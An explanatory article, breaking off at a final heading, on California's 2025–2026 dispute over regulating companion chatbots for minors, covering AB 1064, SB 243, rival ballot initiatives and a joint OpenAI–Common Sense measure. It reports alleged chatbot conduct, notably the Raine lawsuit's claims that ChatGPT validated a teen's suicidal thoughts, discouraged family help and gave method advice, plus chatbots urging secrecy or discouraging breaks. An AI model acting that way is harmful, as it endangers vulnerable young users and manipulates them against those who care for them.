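# California's 2026 ballot initiatives on children and AI chatbots

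## The vetoed bill and the route to the ballot

From October 2025 to September 2026, politicians, technology companies and child-safety groups in California fought over how strictly the state should regulate companion chatbots. These are AI systems that converse in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with a user. The dispute began when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep unsafe companion chatbots away from children. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, then filed a similar proposal for the November 2026 ballot (the Steyer initiative). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a competing one (the OpenAI initiative). In January 2026, the two sides combined their efforts in one measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026).

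The measure never went to voters. Child-safety and consumer groups criticized its wording, its backers shelved it in February, and the Legislature passed its own law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI also supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

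### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Jim Steyer founded and runs Common Sense Media, a San Francisco group that rates films, games and apps for parents and also lobbies on children's use of technology. In 2025 the group tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, services on which users talk with invented personas. Its testers easily got the services to produce sexual material and dangerous advice, and the group concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products.

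The group's best-known figure on the subject comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). In April and May 2025 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Respondents read a definition of AI companions as digital friends or characters built for personal conversation, then answered "How often do you interact with AI companions?" Seventy-two percent had interacted with one at least once, and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month.

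Campaigners for regulation often quoted the 72 percent figure, but it probably overstates how many teenagers use chatbots for company. The survey counted ChatGPT when a teenager used it "as a companion" but not when the same teenager used it for homework, a distinction that is hard to draw in a questionnaire. Robb, the group's head of research, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that some respondents may have confused companions with the language models behind them. A safer figure comes from another question, in which a third of all respondents said they used companions for social interaction or relationships, including 12 percent for emotional or mental health support and 8 percent for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Among those who had tried a companion, a third had discussed a serious matter with it instead of with a person, though 80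 percent spent more time with friends than with companions.

A later survey covered AI in general, which avoids the problem of definition. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used an AI chatbot, and 37 percent of those who used any AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

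Raine's death extended the debate to general-purpose chatbots. He was 16 and lived in Orange County. His family's lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help, gave him extensive advice on methods, encouraged him to drink and helped him draft a note to his parents. Megan Garcia had earlier sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its characters. Legislators could have addressed the Setzer case with a law limited to companion apps, but a law meant to cover what the Raines describe must also apply to general-purpose assistants that millions of teenagers use for schoolwork.

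### What AB 1064 would have prohibited

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media was its sponsor, the Sacramento term for an outside group that promotes a bill. The final text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on matters personal to the user. The definition excludes customer-service bots and systems that a company designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

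An operator could offer such a chatbot to a child, meaning anyone under 18, only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or to take part in illegal activity
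- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the safeguards above

This test is demanding because it depends on what a chatbot could do and applies as soon as a company offers the chatbot, so an operator could break the law before any child is harmed. Language models generate a new reply each time, so a developer can make bad answers rare but can seldom rule them out. Almost any failure that has already been reported in the news is also foreseeable.

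The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 for each violation. The bill would also have created a private right of action, allowing a child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue for actual and punitive damages. Until the end of 2026, the prohibition would have covered only users the operator actually knew were children. From 2027, it would have covered everyone the operator had not "reasonably determined" to be an adult. In practice, this would have pushed companies toward age assurance, which is any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is a child.

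Technology companies fought the bill, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* lists OpenAI's lobbyists among the active opponents. *AB 1064* (Tosney, 2025), the Assembly's analysis of the bill, quotes at length the fullest statement of their case, a letter from a coalition under the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The coalition argued that tips on healthy eating help most children but might encourage an eating disorder that the model has no information about, and that the operator would then be liable. It also asked what the rule on factual accuracy would require of a chatbot when a seven-year-old asks if Santa is real. It argued that companies facing such questions and the threat of lawsuits would shut out everyone under 18.

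Tosney describes the same prohibitions as a narrow and closed list of the most egregious behaviors. The list was closed, but several of its entries depend on judgment. Tosney also confirms that the definition covered general-purpose chatbots, including the version of ChatGPT that Raine used, so the industry was right about the bill's reach. Its claim that companies would have no choice but to exclude minors is weaker. Because the definition required all three features, a company could have avoided the bill by giving teenagers a version that never asked unprompted questions about their feelings, or one that kept no memory between sessions. Removing memory would have made the chatbot a worse tutor, but a tutor does not need to ask unprompted questions about a pupil's emotions.

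The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 6, and the Assembly approved the final version by 60 to 8.

### The veto and Steyer's reply

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. In his message to the Legislature, which Tosney reproduces in full, he supported the bill's aim and called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but objected that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents have to learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that the state cannot prepare them for that by keeping the tools from them. He pointed to another chatbot bill, SB 243, as a framework and promised to work with the Legislature on a further bill in 2026.

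Newsom's argument rests on a prediction about how companies would behave, similar to the one the trade groups had made. He feared a ban on chatbots in general, whereas Common Sense Media usually had companион products in mind. In July 2025 the group had openly called for a ban on companions for minors in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). After the Raine case, no definition could easily separate companions from other chatbots, and AB 1064 did little to distinguish them.

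Steyer responded the same day in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). He called the veto "deeply disappointing" and attributed it to "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby", but did not address the governor's point about a de facto ban. He said he planned to strengthen the bill that autumn and get it through the Legislature quickly in 2026. He did not mention the ballot, but he filed an initiative nine days later.

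### The law Newsom signed instead

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, became law on the day of the veto and took effect on 1 January 2026. It had met far less resistance than the vetoed bill. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, gives the votes as 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly.

SB 243 requires operators to follow certain procedures, whereas AB 1064 set a condition for offering a product to children at all. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for customer-service bots, video game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice assistants. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users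 who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human. Both requirements apply to users of every age. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they made.

The law adds three duties when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. By default, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

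That last duty is narrower than Newsom made it sound. He said in his veto message that SB 243 prevents chatbots from producing "sexually explicit material", but the text covers images and direct urging, so a written erotic role-play with neither appears to fall outside it. AB 1064 would have covered that role-play. All three duties also apply only when the operator "knows" the user is a minor. SB 243 does not require age assurance, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may receive none of these protections. Newsom signed AB 1043, a separate law on age signals from operating systems and app stores, the same day, as listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership* (2025), but it does not take effect until 2027.

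SB 243 is stronger on lawsuits. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. AB 1064 set no minimum award for families, although it allowed punitive damages. SB 243 sets no penalty of its own for the Attorney General to collect.

### How an initiative reaches the California ballot

An initiative statute is an ordinary law that citizens propose by petition and voters adopt by a simple majority. The governor cannot veto it, which explains its appeal to a group whose bill he had just vetoed.

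Proponents first send their text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies within two years, according to Public.Law's *CA Elec Code Section 9001*. The Attorney General posts the text online and takes written comments for 30 days. Proponents may amend the text until five days after the comment period ends, provided the changes are reasonably germane to the original subject, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Elections Code*. After that, they have to file a new measure to make changes.

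Amendment deadlines shaped the merger of January 2026. Based on the filing dates, the Steyer initiative, filed on 22 October, could be amended only until late November, while the OpenAI initiative, filed on 5 December, could be amended until about 9 January. The two sides filed their joint text on 8 January as an amendment to the OpenAI initiative. A new filing would have required another 30 days of public comment.

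Next, the Legislative Analyst, who is the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, and the Director of Finance estimate what the measure would cost state and local government. The Legislative Analyst's Office published its review of the Steyer initiative, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), on 12 December 2025 and its review of the joint measure, *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026), on 27 January 2026. The Attorney General then writes a title and summary of at most 100 words for the petition sheets. Supporters may collect signatures only after this step. The joint measure was cleared to collect signatures on 10 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, which misprints the year as 2025.

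According to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*, a statute needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. For 2026, that came to 546,651 and 874,641 signatures. The lower requirement applies to both the Steyer initiative and the joint measure, because the Legislative Analyst calls each a "statutory initiative" and the joint measure's petition title ends with the words "Initiative statute." LAist correctly reported 546,651, but CalMatters (2026) wrote that the joint measure would amend the state constitution, and a report that MEXC reposted put the requirement at roughly 875,000.

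Proponents have up to 180 days to gather signatures, but counties must verify them at least 131 days before the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*. For the election of 3 November 2026, the deadline was 25 June. Verification can take months, so the Secretary of State suggested submitting petitions by 17 April if counties were to check only a random sample, and by 12 January if they had to check every signature. The January date had passed before the joint measure could circulate. To meet the April date, its backers would have had to collect about 8,300 valid signatures a day for 66 days. The California Secretary of State (2026) certified 14 measures for the ballot on 25 June, none of which dealt with chatbots.

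Proponents may also withdraw a measure at any time before it qualifies, an option that UC Davis traces to the same reform that created the comment period. This lets them offer to drop the measure in exchange for a bill they like. Steyer and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, raised that possibility when they presented their joint text in January 2026.

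## What the two rival initiatives proposed

The Steyer initiative would have enacted AB 1064's chatbot ban as part of a much larger law that also graded other AI products by risk, made new damages available to families and banned phones in schools. The OpenAI initiative would have enacted SB 243 a second time, by popular vote. In the table below, the Steyer column is based on the California Legislative Analyst's Office's review of that measure (2025). The OpenAI column is based on Hiltachk's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2025), which the Sacramento lawyer submitted for the company.

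| | Steyer initiative | OpenAI initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Companion chatbots and other AI products for children; some damages also apply to social media | Companion chatbots |
| Products banned for under-18s | Any that pose an "unacceptable risk" | None |
| Main duties of companies | Registration and independent audits | Suicide-prevention protocol, AI disclosure, break reminders, annual report |
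| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | None of its own |
| Damages for families | The greater of $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages | The greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages |

### The Steyer initiative

Steyer's text regulated two overlapping groups of products, the first of which was companion chatbots. According to *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, a system had to, among other things, simulate "a sustained humanlike relationship with a user" and ask unprompted questions about emotions to count as one. The initiative dropped SB 243's exemptions for voice assistants and video game characters, so a smart speaker could have counted if it behaved like a companion. As with AB 1064, a company could probably have kept its chatbot outside the definition by removing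 the unprompted questions.

Companies would have found it harder to keep their products out of the second group, "covered products". The Legislative Analyst describes these as AI products that companies intend for children, that process children's personal information, or that someone applies directly to children. The Attorney General's official summary for the petition sheets, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), uses the broader phrase "likely to be used by children". The difference matters for a product like ChatGPT, which many children use although OpenAI did not build it specifically for them. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would have had to set the criteria in regulations.

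The department would also have sorted covered products into four levels of risk: low, moderate, high and unacceptable. It would have considered what content a child might see and how the product might influence a child's emotions or behavior. MultiState's examples of high risk are products that affect educational outcomes or target advertisements at children. Companies could have gone on offering those, subject to assessment before and after release. They could not have offered anyone under 18 a product in the top category, which included systems that:

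- collect or process a child's biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial structure
- assess a child's emotional state outside a limited medical context
- scrape images of children's faces from the internet or surveillance footage without parental consent
- generate social scores

The biometric and emotion bans could have conflicted with other efforts to protect children. Some age-assurance tools estimate a person's age from a face scan, which requires processing the facial structure of any child who uses them. SB 243's crisis referrals raise a similar problem, because a chatbot that checks for suicidal thoughts is arguably assessing the user's emotional state. The regulations might have allowed both practices, but the Legislative Analyst mentions only the medical exception.

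The top category also included some companion chatbots. Companies could not have offered children a chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or illegal activity, discouraging a child from seeking professional help, or putting validation of the child ahead of the child's safety. The ban also covered chatbots that CalMatters described as "capable of engaging in erotic or sexually explicit talk". Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* traces this part of the initiative to AB 1064. It was as hard for developers to satisfy as that bill's test, and Newsom's fear of an unintended total ban applied equally to it. MultiState also points to a constitutional risk, because laws on children's online safety face strong First Amendment challenges. In 2025, a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds.

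Developers of products for children would have had to register them with the Attorney General, label them with their level of risk and submit them to independent audits. The Attorney General's department would have certified the auditors and published summaries of their reports in a public database, along with complaints from third parties. Jenner & Block note that legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models.

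The initiative would have required consent for the sale of children's data, although Jenner & Block also describes it as barring such sales. Under existing law, a business needs explicit consent before it sells or shares the personal information of anyone under 16, and that consent must come from a parent if the child is under 13. The initiative would have extended the consent requirement to 16- and 17-year-olds, who could still have agreed to a sale. Companies would also have needed consent to train AI models on what a child typed.

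Companies would have faced far greater financial liability under the Steyer initiative than under SB 243. Besides the state's $25,000 per violation, the initiative would have let children who suffered actual harm, including serious injury or death, sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever was greater. The cap of $1 million per child applied only to the per-violation sum, so a family with more than about $333,000 in actual damages could have sought more than $1 million. If a child had $50,000 in medical costs and a court found ten violations, SB 243 would give the family $50,000, while the initiative would have allowed up to $150,000. Families could also have sought the same damages from AI and social media companies that failed to take appropriate steps to avoid injuring children, even if the harm didn't involve a chatbot.

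The school provisions had little to do with chatbots either. State law already required school boards to adopt a policy limiting or prohibiting smartphones by July 2026. The initiative would have required an outright ban by July 2027 and extended it to other internet-enabled devices, including smartwatches and tablets. The policy could include exceptions, and it had to leave parents at least one way to reach their children. Every three years, a state commission would also have reviewed what the mathematics, science and history curricula taught about AI.

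The Legislative Analyst estimated that regulation and court cases could cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Curriculum reviews would probably add between a few hundred thousand and a couple of million dollars a year, and schools might also face some costs. Registration fees and penalties would go into a new Children's AI Safety Fund and could offset some or all of this spending. The office also said tax revenue might change if companies limited AI features or excluded users under 18. It called that uncertain, whereas the trade groups that fought AB 1064 had said companies would probably exclude minors.

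### The OpenAI initiative

Thomas Hiltachk filed the rival initiative on 5 December 2025. Its text did not name OpenAI, but an OpenAI spokesperson later confirmed the company's involvement to the Sacramento Bee, as Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

Its rules for companies restate SB 243. It repeats the law's definitions of a companion chatbot platform, an operator and sexually explicit conduct word for word, along with the main duties, from the suicide-prevention protocol to the annual report. The initiative would have let families sue on the same terms as SB 243.

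The copy also kept SB 243's gaps on written erotic role-play and on minors whose age the operator does not know. KFI AM 640's *OpenAI Proposes AI Safety Ballot Measure in California* (2025) reported that the measure would introduce age verification and parental controls, but the filed text contains neither.

The new material was in the general provisions at the end, which governed later amendments and rival measures. The Legislature can change an ordinary statute such as SB 243 by a simple majority. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that it cannot change an initiative statute without voter approval unless the initiative allows it. Steyer's text allowed amendments by a majority vote and the governor's signature. OpenAI's required a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature, and the change had to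 be "consistent with" the measure's purposes and further them. If voters had approved OpenAI's measure, legislators would have found it harder to change rules they had written a year earlier.

### The charge that OpenAI wanted to block stronger rules

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, condemned the filing within a week. In his office's statement, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he called it "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" and described SB 243 as only a first step. He was already preparing SB 300, which would have required operators to prevent chatbots from producing any sexually explicit material in exchanges with minors, closing the gap for written role-play. The bill would also have set a stricter standard for age verification. According to CalMatters, other critics called the filing manipulative and said OpenAI had designed it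 to thwart stronger protections.

Padilla overstated some of his objections. He said the initiative would freeze SB 243 "into the Constitution", but it was an initiative statute, not a constitutional amendment. He also said it would make the law "exceptionally difficult" to strengthen. Amendments would have needed two-thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, but AB 1064, the bill the industry fought hardest, had won more than that, with 31 and 60 votes. Still, the higher threshold would have helped the industry, because 14 senators could have blocked an amendment by voting against it or not voting.

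The requirement to further the measure's purposes was a second, less predictable obstacle. The stated purpose was to have SB 243 "implemented as intended" while allowing updates as the technology advanced. A company could have argued in court that a much stricter rule departed from what the Legislature intended in 2025, and the state could have answered that the rule was a necessary update. Legislators might have avoided this dispute by writing a separate law, since the initiative left duties under other laws in place, but a company could then have argued that the new law in effect amended the initiative.

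OpenAI justified its initiative in the filing's opening findings by asserting that "opponents of AI" had tried to block SB 243 before it took effect and to impede innovation, job creation and economic growth. KFI AM 640 reports that the company also believes AI should be safe for children to learn with, without an outright ban. This was a substantive disagreement with Steyer, and Newsom had made much the same point in his veto message. The first argument is hard to credit, because SB 243 was due to take effect within weeks of the filing and did not need voter approval. The Legislative Analyst's review of the Steyer initiative describes no repeal of SB 243 and notes that families could have claimed the new damages in addition to those available under that law.

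The text itself offers the best evidence for the critics. The clause on competing measures mentions the California Kids AI Safety Act by name.

### How a weaker measure could cancel a stronger one

Under California's constitution, if voters approve two conflicting measures on the same day, the provisions of the one with more yes votes prevail where the two conflict. Parts of the Steyer initiative could therefore have taken effect even if it received fewer yes votes than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's did not cover school phones or the sale of data. A clause in OpenAI's initiative prevented this by treating any other measure on the same subject as conflicting and making the one with fewer yes votes "null and void notwithstanding its approval by the voters". Steyer's initiative also had a conflict clause, according to CalMatters and Ballotpedia.

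If the OpenAI initiative had won 58 percent of the vote and the Steyer initiative 55 percent, with the same number of people voting on each, both would have passed but only the OpenAI initiative would have taken effect. The Steyer initiative's provisions, including the chatbot ban, the audits and the phone policy, would have been void.

In this example, everyone who voted for the Steyer initiative may well have voted for the OpenAI initiative too, since both promised to make chatbots safer for children. In that case, 55 percent of voters wanted the stricter law, but the 3 percent who supported only the OpenAI initiative would have decided the result. The majority would have been left with the contents of SB 243, which would now be harder to strengthen. To prevent this, some of Steyer's supporters would have had to vote against a child-safety measure they did not oppose. If 4 percent of all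 voters had done so, the OpenAI initiative would have dropped to 54 percent and the Steyer initiative would have become law.

Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, describe the winner as the measure with the higher majority. Strictly, under OpenAI's clause, the measure with more yes votes would win, so a measure could have won with a slightly lower percentage if more people had voted on it.

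The weaker measure had some advantages. It repeated a law that had passed the Legislature almost unanimously, while the Steyer initiative's petition summary had to mention a phone ban and costs in the tens of millions of dollars. Public opinion was also less settled than Steyer's side might have hoped. MultiState cites a poll in which 72 to 79 percent of respondents wanted AI companies held liable for various kinds of chatbot advice. But when Klaus and colleagues asked California voters in the summer of 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46 percent were concerned and 43 percent were not.

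Two similar measures might also have confused voters into rejecting both. Klaus and colleagues observe that unsure voters tend to vote no, and that only 35 percent of the 401 initiatives on the California ballot since the process began had passed. KFI AM 640 raised the same concern about confusion when OpenAI's plan became public.

OpenAI had little to lose from any of these outcomes. SB 243, which the Legislature had enacted separately, would have remained in force if both initiatives had failed or if Steyer's had finished first. The main cost was the campaign. Ballotpedia reports an average cost of $15.08 per required signature in 2024. At that rate, qualifying a statute for the 2026 ballot would have cost about $8.2 million. Steyer's side had announced an initial $1 million.

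## The joint measure and the objections to its wording

On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they were replacing their rival initiatives with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media said it had written the text, but the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk submitted it as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, which the firm's Thomas Hiltachk had filed (*Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, 2026).

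### What each side gave up

Common Sense Media gave up the strictest parts of the Steyer initiative. CalMatters reported that the joint text no longer banned phones in schools or barred companies from offering minors chatbots capable of erotic talk. The text also dropped the ranking of products by risk and families' right to sue over the new duties. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* identified the loss of that right as the main change in enforcement. The state's standard penalty fell from $25,000 per violation to at most $1,000.

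OpenAI's own initiative had only restated SB 243, so the company accepted many new duties in the joint measure. It would have had to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, limit advertising and data sales, and pay for an independent audit every year.

Steyer said he wanted to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that AI companies needed public trust as a "societal license" to operate. He also hoped the measure would become a model for other states. According to Axios, Steyer told reporters that ideally the Legislature would quickly pass something similar and save the cost of a campaign. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan welcomed the agreement but said the Legislature's role had not changed.

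The most detailed criticism came on 4 February in a letter to the chairs of four legislative committees. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) signed it for eight groups, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Tech Oversight California and Children Now. They made eight objections and asked the legislators to examine the measure rigorously. In a reply quoted in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Common Sense Media called the measure the strongest and most comprehensive law of its kind in the country but did not address the individual objections. OpenAI did not comment in time for the article.

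### Which products and users it covered

The new duties applied to "covered AI systems". The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* defines these as programs open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation and can adapt their responses over several interactions. It excludes systems designed for a narrow topic, systems that only businesses use, and voice assistants for consumer devices.

Bennett and colleagues argue that the business exemption could cover ChatGPT. This is unlikely, because the exemption applies only when all users are businesses, and Common Sense Media named ChatGPT as an example of a covered system. Their objection to the voice-assistant exemption is stronger. SB 243 exempts a voice assistant only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses. The new exemption has no such condition, so a smart speaker that sustained a relationship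 with a child would have remained subject to SB 243 but been exempt from the new parental controls and audits. The coalition also attacks an exemption for video games, but SB 243 already contained it, and the measure did not extend it to the new duties.

The measure would have required companies to use technology that estimates whether each user is a child or an adult, and to treat the result as correct unless they actually knew otherwise. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have been more likely to be recognized as a child than under SB 243. If a company could not determine a user's age, it would have had to apply "default protective safeguards appropriate to the risks", but the measure did not specify those safeguards or require the company to treat the user as a child.

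The coalition's objection on age concerns AB 1043, the law on age signals from operating systems and app stores. The joint measure let companies use those signals in place of their own estimates but did not require them to. If an app store signaled that a user was between 13 and 17 but the company's software estimated that the user was 18 or over, the company could have followed its own estimate, unless a court decided that the signal gave it actual knowledge of the user's age. The coalition is right that this weakened the system the Legislature had just created.

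### "Severe harm" and the duties that depend on it

Every year, companies would have had to assess the "child safety risks" of their systems, take reasonable steps against them and publish a policy describing those steps. The measure defines child safety risks as reasonably foreseeable risks of severe harm, and severe harm as "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence".

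Bennett and colleagues object that the definition of severe harm leaves out mental and emotional distress. They are right, and it also leaves out some physical injuries. One clause required companies to address content that encourages dangerous stunts, but only where the stunts pose a material risk of severe harm. If a child breaks her neck attempting a stunt that a chatbot suggested, the clause, read literally, would not cover her injury because it was an accident, even though the clause was meant for such cases.

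The coalition goes too far in claiming that the child protections apply only to severe harms. The measure also required reasonable steps against content that promotes eating disorders, and against graphic violence or explicit sexual content that is inappropriate for a child's stage of development. Its rules on manipulation covered isolation from family and emotional dependence. None of these duties expressly required a risk of physical injury. But under a later paragraph, companies did not have to go beyond what was reasonable and age-appropriate, "consistent with" their documented child safety risks. The risk assessment had to consider only severe harm, so a company whose assessment did not mention eating disorders could have cited that paragraph to argue that it had little duty to address them.

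### Crisis support and alerts to parents

Companies would also have had to follow a protocol to reduce the risk that their systems promote suicide or self-harm to children. When a system determined that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, it would have had to offer support and refer the child to outside crisis services. If the child's account was linked to a parent's, the company would by default have alerted the parent to any "material risk that the child will suffer severe harm".

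Bennett and colleagues say this wording requires certainty that a child "will" suffer harm, but they leave out the words "material risk", which set a much lower threshold. A system could have found a material risk from a few alarming messages without concluding that the child would probably act on them.

Their other objections to the alerts are sound. Parents would have received them "in a timely manner", with no deadline in hours or minutes. The company could also have withheld an alert if it had a reasonable basis to believe that the alert was not in the child's best interest. This exception makes sense for a child whose parent is abusive, but the measure gave companies no guidance on when to apply it. The letter does not mention another limitation. The measure did not require children to link their accounts, so the parents of a teenager who never did would have received no alerts.

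### The romance clause

The measure would have required companies to tell children that they were dealing with an AI, and to repeat this periodically during long conversations. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps to prevent statements that would lead a child of the user's age to believe that the chatbot was human. The measure's examples of such statements included claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents, and asking for gifts to maintain the relationship.

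One of the examples was "role-playing or simulation of romantic relationships", but only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- it would "involve sexually explicit content"
- it would "instruct the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct"
- it would "materially interfere with real-world relationships"

The first condition would have partly closed the gap SB 243 left on written erotic role-play. But the clause as a whole covered much less than its backers said. Common Sense Media had announced that the measure would prevent AI systems from "simulating romantic relationships" with children, and the same promise appeared in the measure's statement of purpose.

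Suppose a 15-year-old spends an hour every evening with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend. They say they love each other, but nothing sexual happens. The company's software has correctly identified her as a minor.

The measure would not have barred this role-play in itself. The two conditions about sex do not apply. The remaining condition concerns interference with real relationships, but the measure does not define "materially interfere". If the girl kept seeing her friends and talking to her parents as before, the role-play would have been lawful. If she stopped seeing her friends to spend time with the chatbot, the Attorney General could have argued that this condition applied.

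The company would then have had another defense, because the romance clause falls under a rule about children believing that a chatbot is human. Few 15-year-olds would believe this after repeated notices that they are talking to an AI. The Attorney General could have replied that the list covers manipulation that works even when a child knows the truth, such as asking for gifts. The statement of purpose supports this reply, since it mentions simulated romance separately from making children think they are talking to a human. The Attorney General would probably have had the better argument, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by putting romance in its own rule.

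The same list included statements that discourage breaks or suggest that a child needs to return frequently. A chatbot boyfriend that begs her not to log off, or tells her to hide the relationship from her mother, could have come under those examples even if the romance clause did not apply.

Only the Attorney General could have acted on these violations. The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation for failing to implement or maintain safeguards, and $10,000 for willful misconduct or for submitting materially false or misleading information. The measure did not define what counts as one violation. For a missing safeguard that left 10,000 children unprotected, without willful misconduct, the maximum could have been $10 million if each child counted as a separate violation, or $1,000 if the missing safeguard counted as one. The Attorney General could also have sought a court order requiring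 the company to comply.

The girl's parents could not have sued over the romance clause. The Steyer initiative, by contrast, would have barred the company from offering a 15-year-old any chatbot capable of erotic talk, even if her own conversations with it were innocent.

### Parental controls, advertising and data

Parents who linked their accounts to their children's would have had tools to set time limits, turn off the chatbot's memory, stop the company from training AI on the child's data, and block access for children under 13. The company would have had to tell parents if a child changed a setting the parent had chosen. The Steyer initiative was stricter about training because it required consent before a company trained AI on what a child typed. The joint measure required only a control for parents and did not set a default.

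The ban on "child-targeted advertising" was narrower than its name suggests. It covered cross-context behavioral advertising, a term from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. According to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, this means targeting based on a person's activity across numerous websites. The ban would apparently have let a company choose an advertisement based solely on a child's conversation with its own chatbot.

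The joint measure was stricter than the Steyer initiative on sales of children's data. It required a parent's consent for everyone under 18, whereas Steyer's text would have let 16- and 17-year-olds agree to a sale themselves.

Bennett and colleagues claim that OpenAI was probably exempt from this rule. The rule applied only to businesses covered by the privacy act, which generally excludes nonprofits, and they describe OpenAI as a nonprofit. Their claim was out of date. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company has had a for-profit subsidiary since 2019 and announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, on 28 October 2025. A nonprofit foundation controls the corporation but owned only 26 percent of it at the time, with most of the rest belonging to Microsoft, employees and other investors. The definition quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner covers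 companies operated for the "financial benefit of its shareholders or other owners". OpenAI Group fits that description, and its revenue is far above the act's threshold of about $25 million a year.

The coalition also warns that an exception for "business purposes" could let companies train AI on children's conversations. The rule restricted only selling and sharing data, and the exception concerned disclosures to others, so a company training its own model on those conversations would not have needed the exception. The coalition is still right that the measure could have allowed such training, since only the parental control limited it.

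### Audits that the public could not read in full

The independent audits would have tested each system through controlled accounts, without using real children's messages. They would have started at least 180 days after the Attorney General adopted regulations on auditors and methods, but the measure set no deadline for those regulations.

The full audit reports would have been confidential. Bennett and colleagues object in their letter that the Attorney General could publish common findings but could not identify dangerous companies. The measure did limit the annual public report to findings and trends across the industry. But it also required a "high-level" summary of every audit report to appear in a public registry within 90 days, which they do not mention. The measure did not prohibit those summaries from naming the company. Parents might therefore have learned which products had failed,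 though perhaps not how. How much they learned would have depended largely on the Attorney General.

### Who could sue

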